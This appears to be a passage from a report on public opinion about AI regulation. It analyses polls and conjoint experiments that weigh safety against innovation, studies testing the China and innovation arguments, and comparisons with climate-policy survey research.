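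Most respondents still favor regulation when the question doesn't use the "even if" format. Annenberg asked about regulation without mentioning a tradeoff, and about two-thirds wanted more of it. When the AI Policy Institute asked about individual proposals, support ranged from 59% to 71%. These figures are lower than Gallup's and Quinnipiac's, and are probably a better guide to how many Americans want new rules.

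Forcing a choice doesn't guarantee a lopsided result. The May Fox News poll asked the same voters to choose between preventing welfare fraud, even if some eligible people went without benefits, and helping everyone eligible, even if that meant some fraud. Interviewers pressed them to choose, as they did on the AI question, and voters favored helping everyone eligible by 56% to 43%.

The welfare question also gives supporters of AI rules reason for caution. Voters could picture who would lose under each choice, either a family without benefits or a taxpayer paying for fraud. None of the AI polls described a person harmed by slower innovation. A question about a patient who waits six months longer for a diagnostic tool might divide people more evenly, and opponents of regulation could describe the harm that way in an advertisement.

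## Experiments in which people choose between regulatory proposals

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals, such as two possible AI laws, that can differ in several ways. Researchers vary the features at random, which lets them measure how much each one affects people's choices. A forced-choice poll question gives everyone the same two options, so researchers can't tell which part of an option people liked.

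### How the method works

Suppose each proposal has three features: its purpose (safety or innovation), who develops the rules (the government or technology firms), and whether they apply nationally or internationally. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible proposals. Thousands of respondents each see two randomly chosen proposals side by side, say which is better, and then repeat this with new pairs.

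The researchers next calculate how often people chose the proposals that aimed at safety. This percentage is the marginal mean for safety. They do the same for innovation, and the difference between the two percentages is the average effect of changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety.

It is hard to tell how much a real law's purpose affects support for it, because the law has other features too. The EU's AI Act combines a focus on safety with government authority and international cooperation, so someone might like it for any of these reasons. In the experiment, the government develops half of the safety proposals and half of the innovation proposals. Opinions about government therefore affect support for both kinds equally, and the remaining difference in support must come from the proposals' purpose.

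However, randomly varying a proposal's features cannot separate the effect of a feature from the effect of what people assume about it. If the word "safety" makes some respondents expect slower progress, that expectation becomes part of the measured effect of safety. Researchers would have to list the slowdown as a separate feature and vary it too in order to isolate its effect.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

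In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used these three features in an experiment with 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Before each topic, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area, partly so that innovation would not seem vaguer than safety.

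People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a 12-point gap. They also preferred government to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The gap between safety and innovation was similar for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). The warfare questions are closest to the topic of alignment because their introduction mentioned weapons that can operate with little or no human oversight.

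The 56% understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When both aim at safety, exactly one is chosen, so safety proposals win half the time whatever people think. If the computer had drawn every feature independently, the purposes would have matched in half of the pairs. The 56% would then be the average of 50% in those pairs and 62% in the rest.

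However, the survey software never showed two identical proposals. Each proposal could therefore appear beside only seven others, three of which shared its purpose, so the purposes matched in 3/7 of pairs, or 43%. With the marginal mean at its more exact value of 56.3%, and *x* as safety's share when the purposes differed:

**56.3% = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *x*), so *x* ≈ 61%**

In *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, Ganter (2021) criticized the usual measure because it mixes people's preferences with effects of how an experiment combines features. Ganter proposed a different measure for researchers who want to describe preferences.

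The same calculation for each country gives these results:

| Country | Gap between safety and innovation, in points | Safety's share when the purposes differed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |

The Chinese gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If people had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The Indian gap also narrowly missed the usual 5% cutoff. Both gaps were statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that correct for underrepresented groups. The Indian estimate is imprecise because the weights made some respondents count 17 times as much as the average respondent.

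Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while Indians agreed least, at 4.8. People in China apparently wanted regulation but hardly cared whether it promoted safety or innovation, which a poll asking only whether AI needs regulation would not show.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about technology-driven economic growth. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity rather than a risk, so they may have expected little benefit from safety rules. In the model of support, the first explanation corresponds to a larger weight on capability and the second to a smaller expected safety gain, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

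Across the whole sample, people preferred safety more strongly if they considered AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference to this preference.

Safety mattered less to elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller among these 1,632 respondents than among the 6,446 who had none of the three. This could matter politically, because most lawmakers and executives are elites by this definition. However, support for regulating AI in general rose with both education and income.

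The gap between elites and other respondents may partly reflect differences between countries, because the comparison pools all seven. Respondents with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only 13% or 14% of the German, British and American samples. The elite group therefore probably contains many people from the two countries where respondents cared least about safety. Like Chinese respondents, elites also preferred government to technology firms more than others did. Comparing elites with other people in the same country would be a better test.

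### Why simple polls find larger majorities

When two proposals had different purposes, people in the United States chose the one aimed at safety by about 65% to 35%. Simple polls have found much larger margins, such as 80% to 9% in Gallup's. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% favored required safety measures and government approval before release, while 7% favored no regulation.

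Part of the difference comes from careless or confused answers. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint experiments with American respondents and showed each person one pair of options twice within minutes. People made the same choice only about 75% of the time, while random choice would have produced 50%. None of the 9,472 people in the full set of surveys reported noticing a repeated question. When they repeated a survey after a week, people gave the same answer to three simple questions 87% to 97% of the time, but made the same conjoint choice only 80% of the time.

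If people have real preferences but sometimes choose the wrong proposal by mistake, 75% agreement implies that about 15% of choices are mistakes. Random mistakes pull every result toward 50%. To correct for them, Clayton and colleagues subtract the error rate from the observed share and divide by one minus twice the error rate. For the American respondents, this gives:

**(65% − 15%) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 71%**

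Across all seven countries, the correction raises safety's share from 61% to about 66%. The corrected figures assume that Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents made mistakes at the rate found in other experiments. They certainly made some mistakes, since they chose whichever proposal the survey listed first 56% of the time, and 39% failed a demanding attention check. But the preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed the check.

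The options in the conjoint experiment were also closer in appeal than those in many polls. The alternative to safety was regulation that promotes innovation, which sounds attractive and has no stated danger, whereas the alternative in polls has often been more public risk or no regulation. Respondents in the experiment also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the neutral point of 4. Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its rating by only 0.22 points, so many people who chose safety must have liked the innovation proposal almost as much.

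When a poll offered a more attractive alternative, its result was closer to the conjoint result. In Change Research's first poll, which contrasted strict rules with the chance to innovate and compete, 76% of voters who took a side chose safety, five points above the corrected conjoint result of 71%.

The corrected figure is still a share of choices, not of people. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that a conjoint effect can point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer safety to innovation as a proposal's purpose but care even more about who develops the rules. When the purposes differ, these 60 always choose safety if both proposals have the same developer and choose it half the time otherwise. If the developers match in half of the pairs, they choose safety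 75% of the time on average. The other 40 always choose innovation. Safety then wins only 45% of these choices (0.60 × 75%), even though 60% of people prefer it.

### When a ban would cost jobs

Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that any proposal would have a downside. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, varied the economic consequences of AI. In 2019, Ehret asked each of 932 people from opt-in panels in five countries to compare five pairs of algorithms and choose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied in seven features, including whether they created jobs, whether they put people like the respondent at risk of unemployment, and how they treated users' data.

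The table gives the change in the probability that people would choose to prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points:

| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

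The unemployment figure for India refers to a "somewhat high" risk. There were fewer than 200 people per country on average, so several of the smaller effects could be due to chance, including the effect of discrimination in China and India.

Prohibiting an algorithm that would create jobs means giving up those jobs. The second row therefore roughly measures how much an expected economic loss reduces support for a restriction, which appears to be 7 to 14 points. Ehret notes that job creation and unemployment had effects of similar size, even though the new jobs would go to society as a whole and the unemployment would hit people like the respondent.

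The first row points to one reason why some people may see slower AI as a benefit: they fear losing their jobs to it.

To compare economic and ethical concerns, Ehret used these effects to predict how people would judge eight imaginary algorithms. The least ethical one took data without consent, discriminated, made choices between humans and money, and was impossible to understand. Even when it created jobs and posed little risk of unemployment, predicted demand for prohibiting it was no lower than average in any country, and was above average in Germany and possibly the United Kingdom. For an algorithm that was good in all four respects, predicted demand for prohibition was no higher than average, even if it destroyed jobs and created none. In China and India, predicted demand for prohibiting such an algorithm was below average only if it both created jobs and posed little risk of unemployment.

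Ehret concluded that ethical problems "vastly" outweigh economic benefits, but the comparison sets four ethical features against two economic ones. The comparison is more even with only the two ethical features in the table, which total 39 points in Germany, against 28 for the two economic features. In Britain, the totals are nearly equal, at 24 and 25. The economic features weigh more in Chile (20 against 6), China (20 against 13) and India (14 against 10). Economic losses can therefore matter as much as ethical concerns, at least outside Germany.

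The predictions also come from a model that adds up the effects of separate features, so it can't show whether people care less about jobs when an algorithm is unethical, or forgive discrimination when an algorithm creates enough jobs.

Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar contrast between countries six years later. In both experiments, people in Germany and the United Kingdom gave more weight to preventing harm than people in China and India did. Ehret's Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and male, but the agreement between the two experiments makes it less likely that the weak preference for safety in the larger study was an artifact of its panels.

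### Experiments with a price

Market researchers often include a price among the features so they can express the value of every other feature in money. If a $1 increase makes people 1 percentage point less likely to choose a product, and an unwelcome feature makes them 5 points less likely, avoiding the feature is worth about $5 to them.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) applies this method to subscriptions for AI assistants. In each of six choices, respondents picked one of two plans or declined both. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. People would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These values apply only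 to people who would choose one of the plans.

The study treats human review as a threat to privacy, but reviewers can also catch people who use AI to plan attacks. A rule that required companies to have staff read suspicious conversations could therefore bother users more than a small price increase would, because they would lose privacy. A poll about slower innovation would not measure this concern, which is unrelated to capability.

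A price can also make a safety feature less attractive. König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, found that people hardly cared about the energy efficiency of personal assistants. They valued assistants that could explain themselves, but minor costs were enough to cancel that value. This fits the experiments by Nussberger and colleagues, in which people wanted an understandable AI until they had to give up accuracy for it.

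König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would not produce explainable, sustainable AI and that regulation was needed. Some of their respondents might agree, because a person who buys a safer assistant pays the full price but does little to protect society from everyone else's AI, whereas a law would apply to all companies. Willingness to pay for a product is therefore a poor measure of support for a law, since someone could sensibly refuse to pay extra for a safer assistant and still vote for a rule that raised everyone's prices.

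Economists can also estimate how much safety is worth without asking the public to choose. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would then be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of output each year, depending on how well the spending works. This estimates how much people should be willing to give up, but voters may think the risk is much smaller or doubt that a law would reduce it.

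In *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, An and Zhu (2026) registered a plan to test whether making such choices changes people's priorities. The 2,000 participants will rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in AI systems that manage traffic. Most will then choose between systems that differ in all three, while a control group reads a neutral description, and everyone will rate the three goals again. If the ratings change, the weights in the model of support are less fixed than assumed, and a campaign that made voters think about tradeoffs could change how much they care about capability as well as what they expect to lose.

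### Testing priorities and testing expected costs

The seven-country experiment tests people's priorities. Ana and Ben could both choose safety in every pair, although they expect very different losses of capability. Because no proposal came with a stated downside, their choices would not show this difference or what either would do if they learned that a rule delayed AI by five months.

Ehret's experiment comes closer to testing the effect of an expected loss, because it randomly varied which algorithms would create jobs. People were less willing to prohibit those algorithms, so the expected loss itself must have reduced support for the restriction. But the loss was of jobs, not capability or the lead over China. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so their choices show which algorithms they would rather prohibit, not whether they wanted any prohibited.

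A conjoint experiment on AI safety could vary what a rule requires and how long it would delay new models. One proposal might require independent testing and cause a two-week delay, while another might require only a published safety plan and cause no delay. Researchers could also vary whether China would catch up. If required testing raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points and each month of delay lowered it by 3, people would on average accept up to four months of delay in exchange for testing.

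To learn how much the belief that testing causes delay affects support outside the experiment, the researchers would also have to ask people beforehand how long a delay they expect. If most expected two weeks, the belief would reduce support by only about 1.5 points, but if most expected a year, the average respondent would prefer no testing.

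## Experiments that present the argument that regulation costs innovation

The conjoint experiments did not present respondents with arguments for or against regulation. In a real dispute over an AI law, opponents would tell voters that the law will slow American laboratories, make AI products worse or help China, and supporters would respond. If support then fell, voters might have come to expect a larger loss from the law, to care more about a loss they already expected, or to like AI more in general. A fact-check could reverse the first change but would do little about the other two.

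Few researchers have tested how the argument that regulation slows innovation affects support for regulation. Measuring how much it reduces support requires an experiment that randomly assigns who hears it. A survey in which everyone hears both sides can show that people find the argument convincing and still want rules, but it can't measure that effect.

### Hearing both sides

In July and August 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland had 1,202 adults read a briefing on AI and then judge arguments about a proposed rule requiring AI programs to pass a test before being used for decisions such as lending and hiring. The questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), alternates five arguments for the test with five against. The Program for Public Consultation says experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text.

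Two of the opposing arguments were versions of the belief that safety requirements reduce capability. The first was that government caution would slow development, raise prices and "hurt innovation", and 60% of respondents found it very or somewhat convincing. The second was that federal officials could put political values ahead of competence, which would leave AI programs "worse at their jobs". It was convincing to 69%, the highest share for any opposing argument. The argument about performance therefore convinced more respondents than the one about innovation, but it concerned biased officials rather than safety testing itself.

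The arguments for the test each convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents. Their advantage is clearer in the "very convincing" ratings, which 33% to 47% of respondents gave the supporting arguments and only 19% to 25% gave the opposing ones. The supporting argument that caution is better "even if it means slowing down some innovation" convinced 84%.

In the end, 79% favored the test, and 78% favored letting the government audit programs already in use, a proposal presented without arguments. At least 48% of respondents must have found the "worse at their jobs" argument convincing and still favored the test. Ben, the invented respondent who expects a large loss, would do the same. Only 70% rated the test above "just tolerable", the midpoint of the acceptability scale, so at least 9% favored a rule that they found tolerable at best.

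These figures don't show how much the opposing arguments reduced support, because everyone read all ten arguments before saying whether they favored the test. Perhaps 79% would have favored it without reading any. Or the opposing arguments may have lowered support by 15 points and the supporting arguments raised it by the same amount. The last argument respondents read before answering was an opposing one, the "worse at their jobs" argument.

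"Convincing" is also a loose measure of belief, because some people seem to call most arguments convincing. Republicans were more receptive to the opposing arguments than Democrats or independents, yet 84% of them favored the test, the highest share of the three groups. Independents were the least receptive to the supporting arguments and no more receptive than Democrats to the opposing ones, and only 63% of them favored the test. If finding the argument that regulation hurts innovation convincing strongly reduced support, Republicans should have favored the test least, unless something else offset the effect.

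A comparison over time is more informative. The same program's survey of February 2024 put the same arguments to 3,610 registered voters:

| Argument against the test | Convincing in 2024 | Convincing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution will hurt innovation | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can address risks faster than government | 59% | 64% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | 56% | 62% |
| Companies have no interest in harming customers | 49% | 59% |
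| Officials will make AI worse at its job | 66% | 69% |
| **Favor the test** | **81%** | **79%** |

Every opposing argument became more convincing, by 3 to 10 points, while support for the test fell by only 2. If many supporters had been like Ana, who favors rules because she expects them to have no downsides, the nine-point rise for the innovation argument might have reduced support more. But the 2025 survey included people who aren't registered to vote and recruited from different panels, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who answered.

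The Maryland researchers also tested a version of the argument about rivals by asking about an international treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human making the decision. Opponents argued that countries and terrorist groups outside the treaty would gain an advantage, and that "we should not tie our arm behind our back". 60% found the argument convincing, but 74% favored the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. As part of the same argument, opponents said that AI weapons would reduce civilian casualties and keep soldiers safer, so some of the 60% may have been responding to that claim rather than the one about rivals.

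### Asking the same people twice

Unlike the Maryland researchers, pollsters for America's New Majority Project measured support both before and after people considered the threat from China. The project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports an online survey of 2,000 registered voters on May 11–14 of that year. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran the survey with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich.

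The pollsters first asked whether voters preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development, and voters preferred limits by 66% to 19%. Voters then read that slowing AI in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader. Chinese leadership was the greater risk to the safety of Americans according to 43%, while 36% said rapid American development was. The pollsters next asked whether the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an international agreement to limit AI, and 74% had no trust that it would.

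When the pollsters then repeated their first question, 33% wanted development as quickly as possible, up 14 points, and 50% wanted limits, down 16 points.

This is a large change for a few minutes of questions, but the survey can't show that the China argument caused all of it, because no comparison group answered the first question twice without the questions about China in between. Some voters may have changed their answers because they had thought about AI for longer. Others may have guessed what the pollsters hoped to hear, since repeating the question right after two about China is a strong hint. Random carelessness is less likely, because it would have affected the first answers as much as the second.

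Asking twice can also make an argument look weaker than it is, because people who want to appear consistent may repeat an answer they no longer believe. The pollsters could have avoided both problems by asking about speed only once and putting the China questions first for a random half of the voters. With 1,000 people in each half, a 14-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the sample was more than large enough.

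No one defended limits against the China argument either. The question about trust made that argument harder to answer by reminding voters that China might break an agreement to slow both countries. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar worry in 2026 focus groups, where some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself.

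The results by generation give a clue to how the argument works:

| Generation | China's leadership is the greater risk | Wanted speed, first answer | Wanted speed, second answer | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 23% | 34% | 35% | +1 |
| Millennials | 41% | 25% | 33% | +8 |
| Gen X | 44% | 16% | 36% | +20 |
| Baby boomers and older | 49% | 14% | 30% | +16 |

Gen Z voters were the most in favor of speed at first and the least worried about China, and their answers barely changed after the pollsters brought up China. Older voters were more cautious about AI until then. This fits the age pattern in the Fox News polls, and older Americans also value the lead in AI more. But older voters had more room to change, because so few of them had chosen speed the first time.

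Party made less difference. The share who wanted speed rose from 19% to 35% among Republicans and from 24% to 36% among Democrats. In May 2024, the White House had not yet adopted the China argument, and Democrats may be less open to it now that they associate it with Trump.

### Messages to random groups

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran an early randomized test of an argument about China. All the American respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some also read a short news article. One version quoted a senior national security official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Two other versions warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

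The respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that it should work with China to avoid the dangers, possibly through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The article about staying ahead did little to change agreement with either statement. This is evidence against the idea that any mention of China makes Americans give up on safety, because the statement about cooperation explicitly traded some of the country's lead for safety. But the comparison group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment could only measure the effect of further argument, and the article may have added little to what people had just read.

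Of six possible effects (three articles on two statements), only one stood out. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, according to Zhang and Dafoe. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war but had little effect, which makes the Musk result harder to trust. That result may have been partly due to chance or to Musk's reputation at the time.

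Later experiments have mostly tested messages about AI's benefits and risks. These bear on the argument about innovation because people who expect more from AI have more to lose if a rule delays it. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs and education, one on how it could harm them, or only a definition of AI. The article about benefits made people more optimistic about AI's effects, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly reduce how important they considered federal regulation. The article about risks increased the importance they gave to regulation by 0.21 points.

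That experiment is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while people in the comparison group had no article to read. The remaining readers were therefore probably more patient than the comparison group, and patient people may have different views on regulation.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured both a specific belief about AI and support for a related rule. They recruited 2,142 Americans and gave most of them a short text. The positive text said that AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies. The negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100:

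| Text | Change in belief that AI helps the environment | Change in support for environmental regulation of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Negative | −29.4 | +5.4 |

The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages, but the evidence for this is weak. If the positive text had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% cutoff. The cutoff was also easier to meet than usual, because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a fall and counted only falls. Support did fall significantly, by 6.0 points, when the positive text cited a news article instead of a scientific study. But the source made almost no difference to their other results, so this fall may be due to chance.

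Whatever the exact effect, people changed their beliefs much more than their support for regulation. For both texts, a 10-point change in belief went with about a 2-point change in support. Average support in the comparison group was 42, so people who read the positive text still favored regulation by a wide margin. If the argument about innovation works similarly, an advertisement could persuade many people that a rule will slow AI while reducing support for the rule only slightly.

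This comparison is limited because the positive text did not mention any drawbacks of regulation. If the text reduced support at all, it probably did so by making environmental rules seem less necessary. An argument that regulation reduces innovation could have a larger effect on people who care a lot about AI's progress.

The positive text doesn't seem to have improved people's general feeling about AI, since it had no significant effect on what they expected AI to do to their own lives, their work or humanity. The negative text affected more than views about the environment, lowering expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this difference may be because the positive text was mostly about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. The warning also had larger effects than the good news in the experiment with mock news articles.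 Opponents of regulation may therefore find it harder to gain support by praising AI than its supporters do by describing AI's dangers.

### Optimistic and balanced speeches

Randomized experiments that present the innovation or China argument against a specific AI safety rule are hard to find, as are ones that add a rebuttal. The closest recent experiment is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). It used fictional political speeches and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

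The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country "at the cutting edge of technological progress". The speaker vowed not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology. This is close to the case Sacks and Cruz make, although the speech didn't mention China or say what any rule would cost. A pessimistic speech warned of lost jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech described both possibilities and promised policies of each kind. Some participants read no speech. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

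Without a speech, 64% said yes. The table shows how much each speech changed that share, in percentage points:

| Speech | All three countries | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |

The optimistic speech slightly reduced demand for intervention, but most people still wanted politicians to act. The effect was larger in the United States than in Germany, but given the margin of error, the US effect could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 9.8 points, so Americans may not be much easier to persuade.

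"Intervene" could mean regulating AI or subsidizing it, so Battiston and colleagues also let people pick policies from a list. The optimistic speech did not reduce support for constraints on large technology companies, which included stronger regulation of AI and social media, and if anything raised it slightly. People may have become less supportive of government action in general but not of particular rules. However, the regulation on the list concerned privacy and personal data, not control over advanced AI.

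When respondents gave their reasons for or against intervention, the speech also increased the share using pro-market arguments by 8.3 points, about three times as much as it reduced demand for intervention. Some people had apparently absorbed the case against government action without changing their position, much as Brodeur's participants changed their beliefs more than their support for regulation.

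The fall in support for intervention came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs before they read the speech. If the speech made them less worried, they would expect less benefit from intervention, and their support would fall even if their view of its effect on innovation stayed the same. The share who mentioned job losses as a reason to intervene did fall, by 2.9 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that support can fall when people are reassured about jobs than that it can fall when they fear losing innovation.

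The balanced speech comes closest to giving people both the innovation argument and an answer to it. It made the same promise of productivity and new jobs as the optimistic speech but added the risks, and demand for intervention rose instead of falling, with a gap of 6.6 points between the two speeches. The optimistic case might therefore not reduce support for regulation in a campaign where voters hear both sides. But the fictional politician in the balanced speech also promised "thoughtful interventions", so some people may have followed the speaker's recommendation rather than weighed the arguments.

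### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, so respondents had heard a lot about politics since the speeches.

The follow-up is better evidence that the pessimistic speech's effect wore off than that the optimistic speech's did. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two was about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 9.3-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if it had lasted, but could easily have missed an effect of 2.6 points.

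Even for the first measurement, researchers need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point change from 64%. They need fewer if they adjust for other traits, which makes the estimate more precise. A change that size could decide a close referendum, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split in half, would usually miss it.

Campaigns also differ from these experiments in ways that could make the innovation argument more or less persuasive. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, so they gave it more attention than most voters give an advertisement. But they saw it during a single survey, while a campaign can repeat a message for months and have a politician voters already trust deliver it.

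## Surveys and experiments on climate policy, nuclear power and vaccines

Americans have heard for decades that environmental rules slow economic growth, while the argument that AI safety rules slow innovation has only recently begun to reach them. Pollsters have therefore been able to track support for environmental rules through recessions and jumps in energy prices. Researchers have also compared what people think a climate policy would cost them with the real figures, and tested whether correcting them changes their minds. Other studies look at how people weigh safety against energy, in the case of nuclear power, and against speed, in the case of vaccines.

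### The environment against growth

Since the 1980s, Gallup has asked Americans whether to put environmental protection first, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", or economic growth first, even if the environment suffers. Its question about AI rules has almost the same wording. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low* reports that 58% put the environment first and 34% put growth first in March 2026. In March 2005, the figures were 53% and 36%.

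More respondents have prioritized the environment than economic growth in most years since 1984, but not from 2009 to 2013. NHPR's *Gallup* (2014) reports that growth led for the first time in 2009, during the Great Recession, and that the environment was ahead again by 2014, with 50%.

Gallup did not ask how much growth people expected to lose to environmental rules. The recession may have led them to expect a bigger loss, since struggling companies have less money to spare. But a simpler explanation is that people who feared for their jobs cared more about growth. In the model of support, that would change the weight people put on a cost, not the size of the cost they expect.

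This kind of change could turn away different supporters than a persuasive advertisement would. Ana, the invented respondent who expects an AI rule not to reduce capability, would support it no matter how much she came to care about capability. Ben expects a capability loss of 8 and gives capability a weight of 0.5. If an event raised that weight above 0.8, he would oppose the rule even if he had learned nothing new about it.

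Responses to Gallup's other environmental question, which asks whether to prioritize environmental protection or energy production, changed in a similar way. Americans now favor protection by 57% to 36%, but they were more divided between 2009 and 2013, when gas prices were high, and at times leaned toward energy. Support for prioritizing economic growth was also high in those years, so answers to both questions may have reflected the same economic worries.

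Opinion now differs by party far more on environmental protection than on AI regulation. In the 2026 survey, 91% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to protect the environment, a gap of 68 points. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the equivalent question about AI regulation, the gap was 22 points. The national totals were similar, though, with 63% saying "too little" and 7% "too much" about the environment, compared with 68% and 8% about AI. AI regulation could therefore become as partisan as environmental protection without much change in the national totals.

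Many people would rather not choose between the environment and economic growth. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026) reports a survey of more than 30,000 people in 33 markets. The share who gave the two equal priority was roughly 45 points higher than in 2017, according to Trellis' *Growth at any cost is losing its luster*. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, because GlobeScan interviewed people in person or by telephone in 2017 and online in 2026. But a large group that wants both goals would not show up in a poll that makes everyone pick one, as most AI polls do.

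### What happens when a climate agreement has a price

Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, told people what a climate agreement would cost households, whereas Gallup's respondents had to imagine the lost growth. The conjoint experiment, published the next year as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, included about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared four pairs of agreements that varied in their monthly cost to the average household, how countries would share the costs, how many would take part, who would monitor them, and what penalty they would face for missing their targets.

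Cost affected people's choices more than anything else. Raising it from 0.5% to 1% of the country's economic output reduced an agreement's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, and raising it to 2% reduced that chance by about 25 points. If respondents chose carelessly as often as those in Clayton and colleagues' repeated conjoint experiments, the true effect of the first increase would be about 14 points.

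Bechtel and Scheve also estimated the effect of an extra 10 euros, pounds or dollars a month. Britons seem much more sensitive to cost than Americans by that measure, but the difference nearly disappears when the cost is a share of output:

| Country | Monthly household cost at 1% of output | Fall in support per extra 10 a month, in points | Fall per extra 0.5% of output, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
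| France | €56 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Germany | €77 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| United Kingdom | £30 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| United States | $107 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

The last column multiplies the effect of each extra euro, pound or dollar by half the monthly cost in the first column. A later experiment in Germany had almost the same result. ECONtribute, a German economics research group, reports that raising the monthly cost from €39 to €77 reduced support by seven points.

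That experiment also varied what other countries did. When other industrialized countries imposed high costs on their own households, the cost increase in Germany reduced support by only about five points. People in the 2012 experiment also preferred agreements with more members. Expanding an agreement from 20 countries to 80 raised its chance of being chosen by 9 points. Expanding it from 20 to 160 raised that chance by 15 points, more than enough to offset the first increase in cost.

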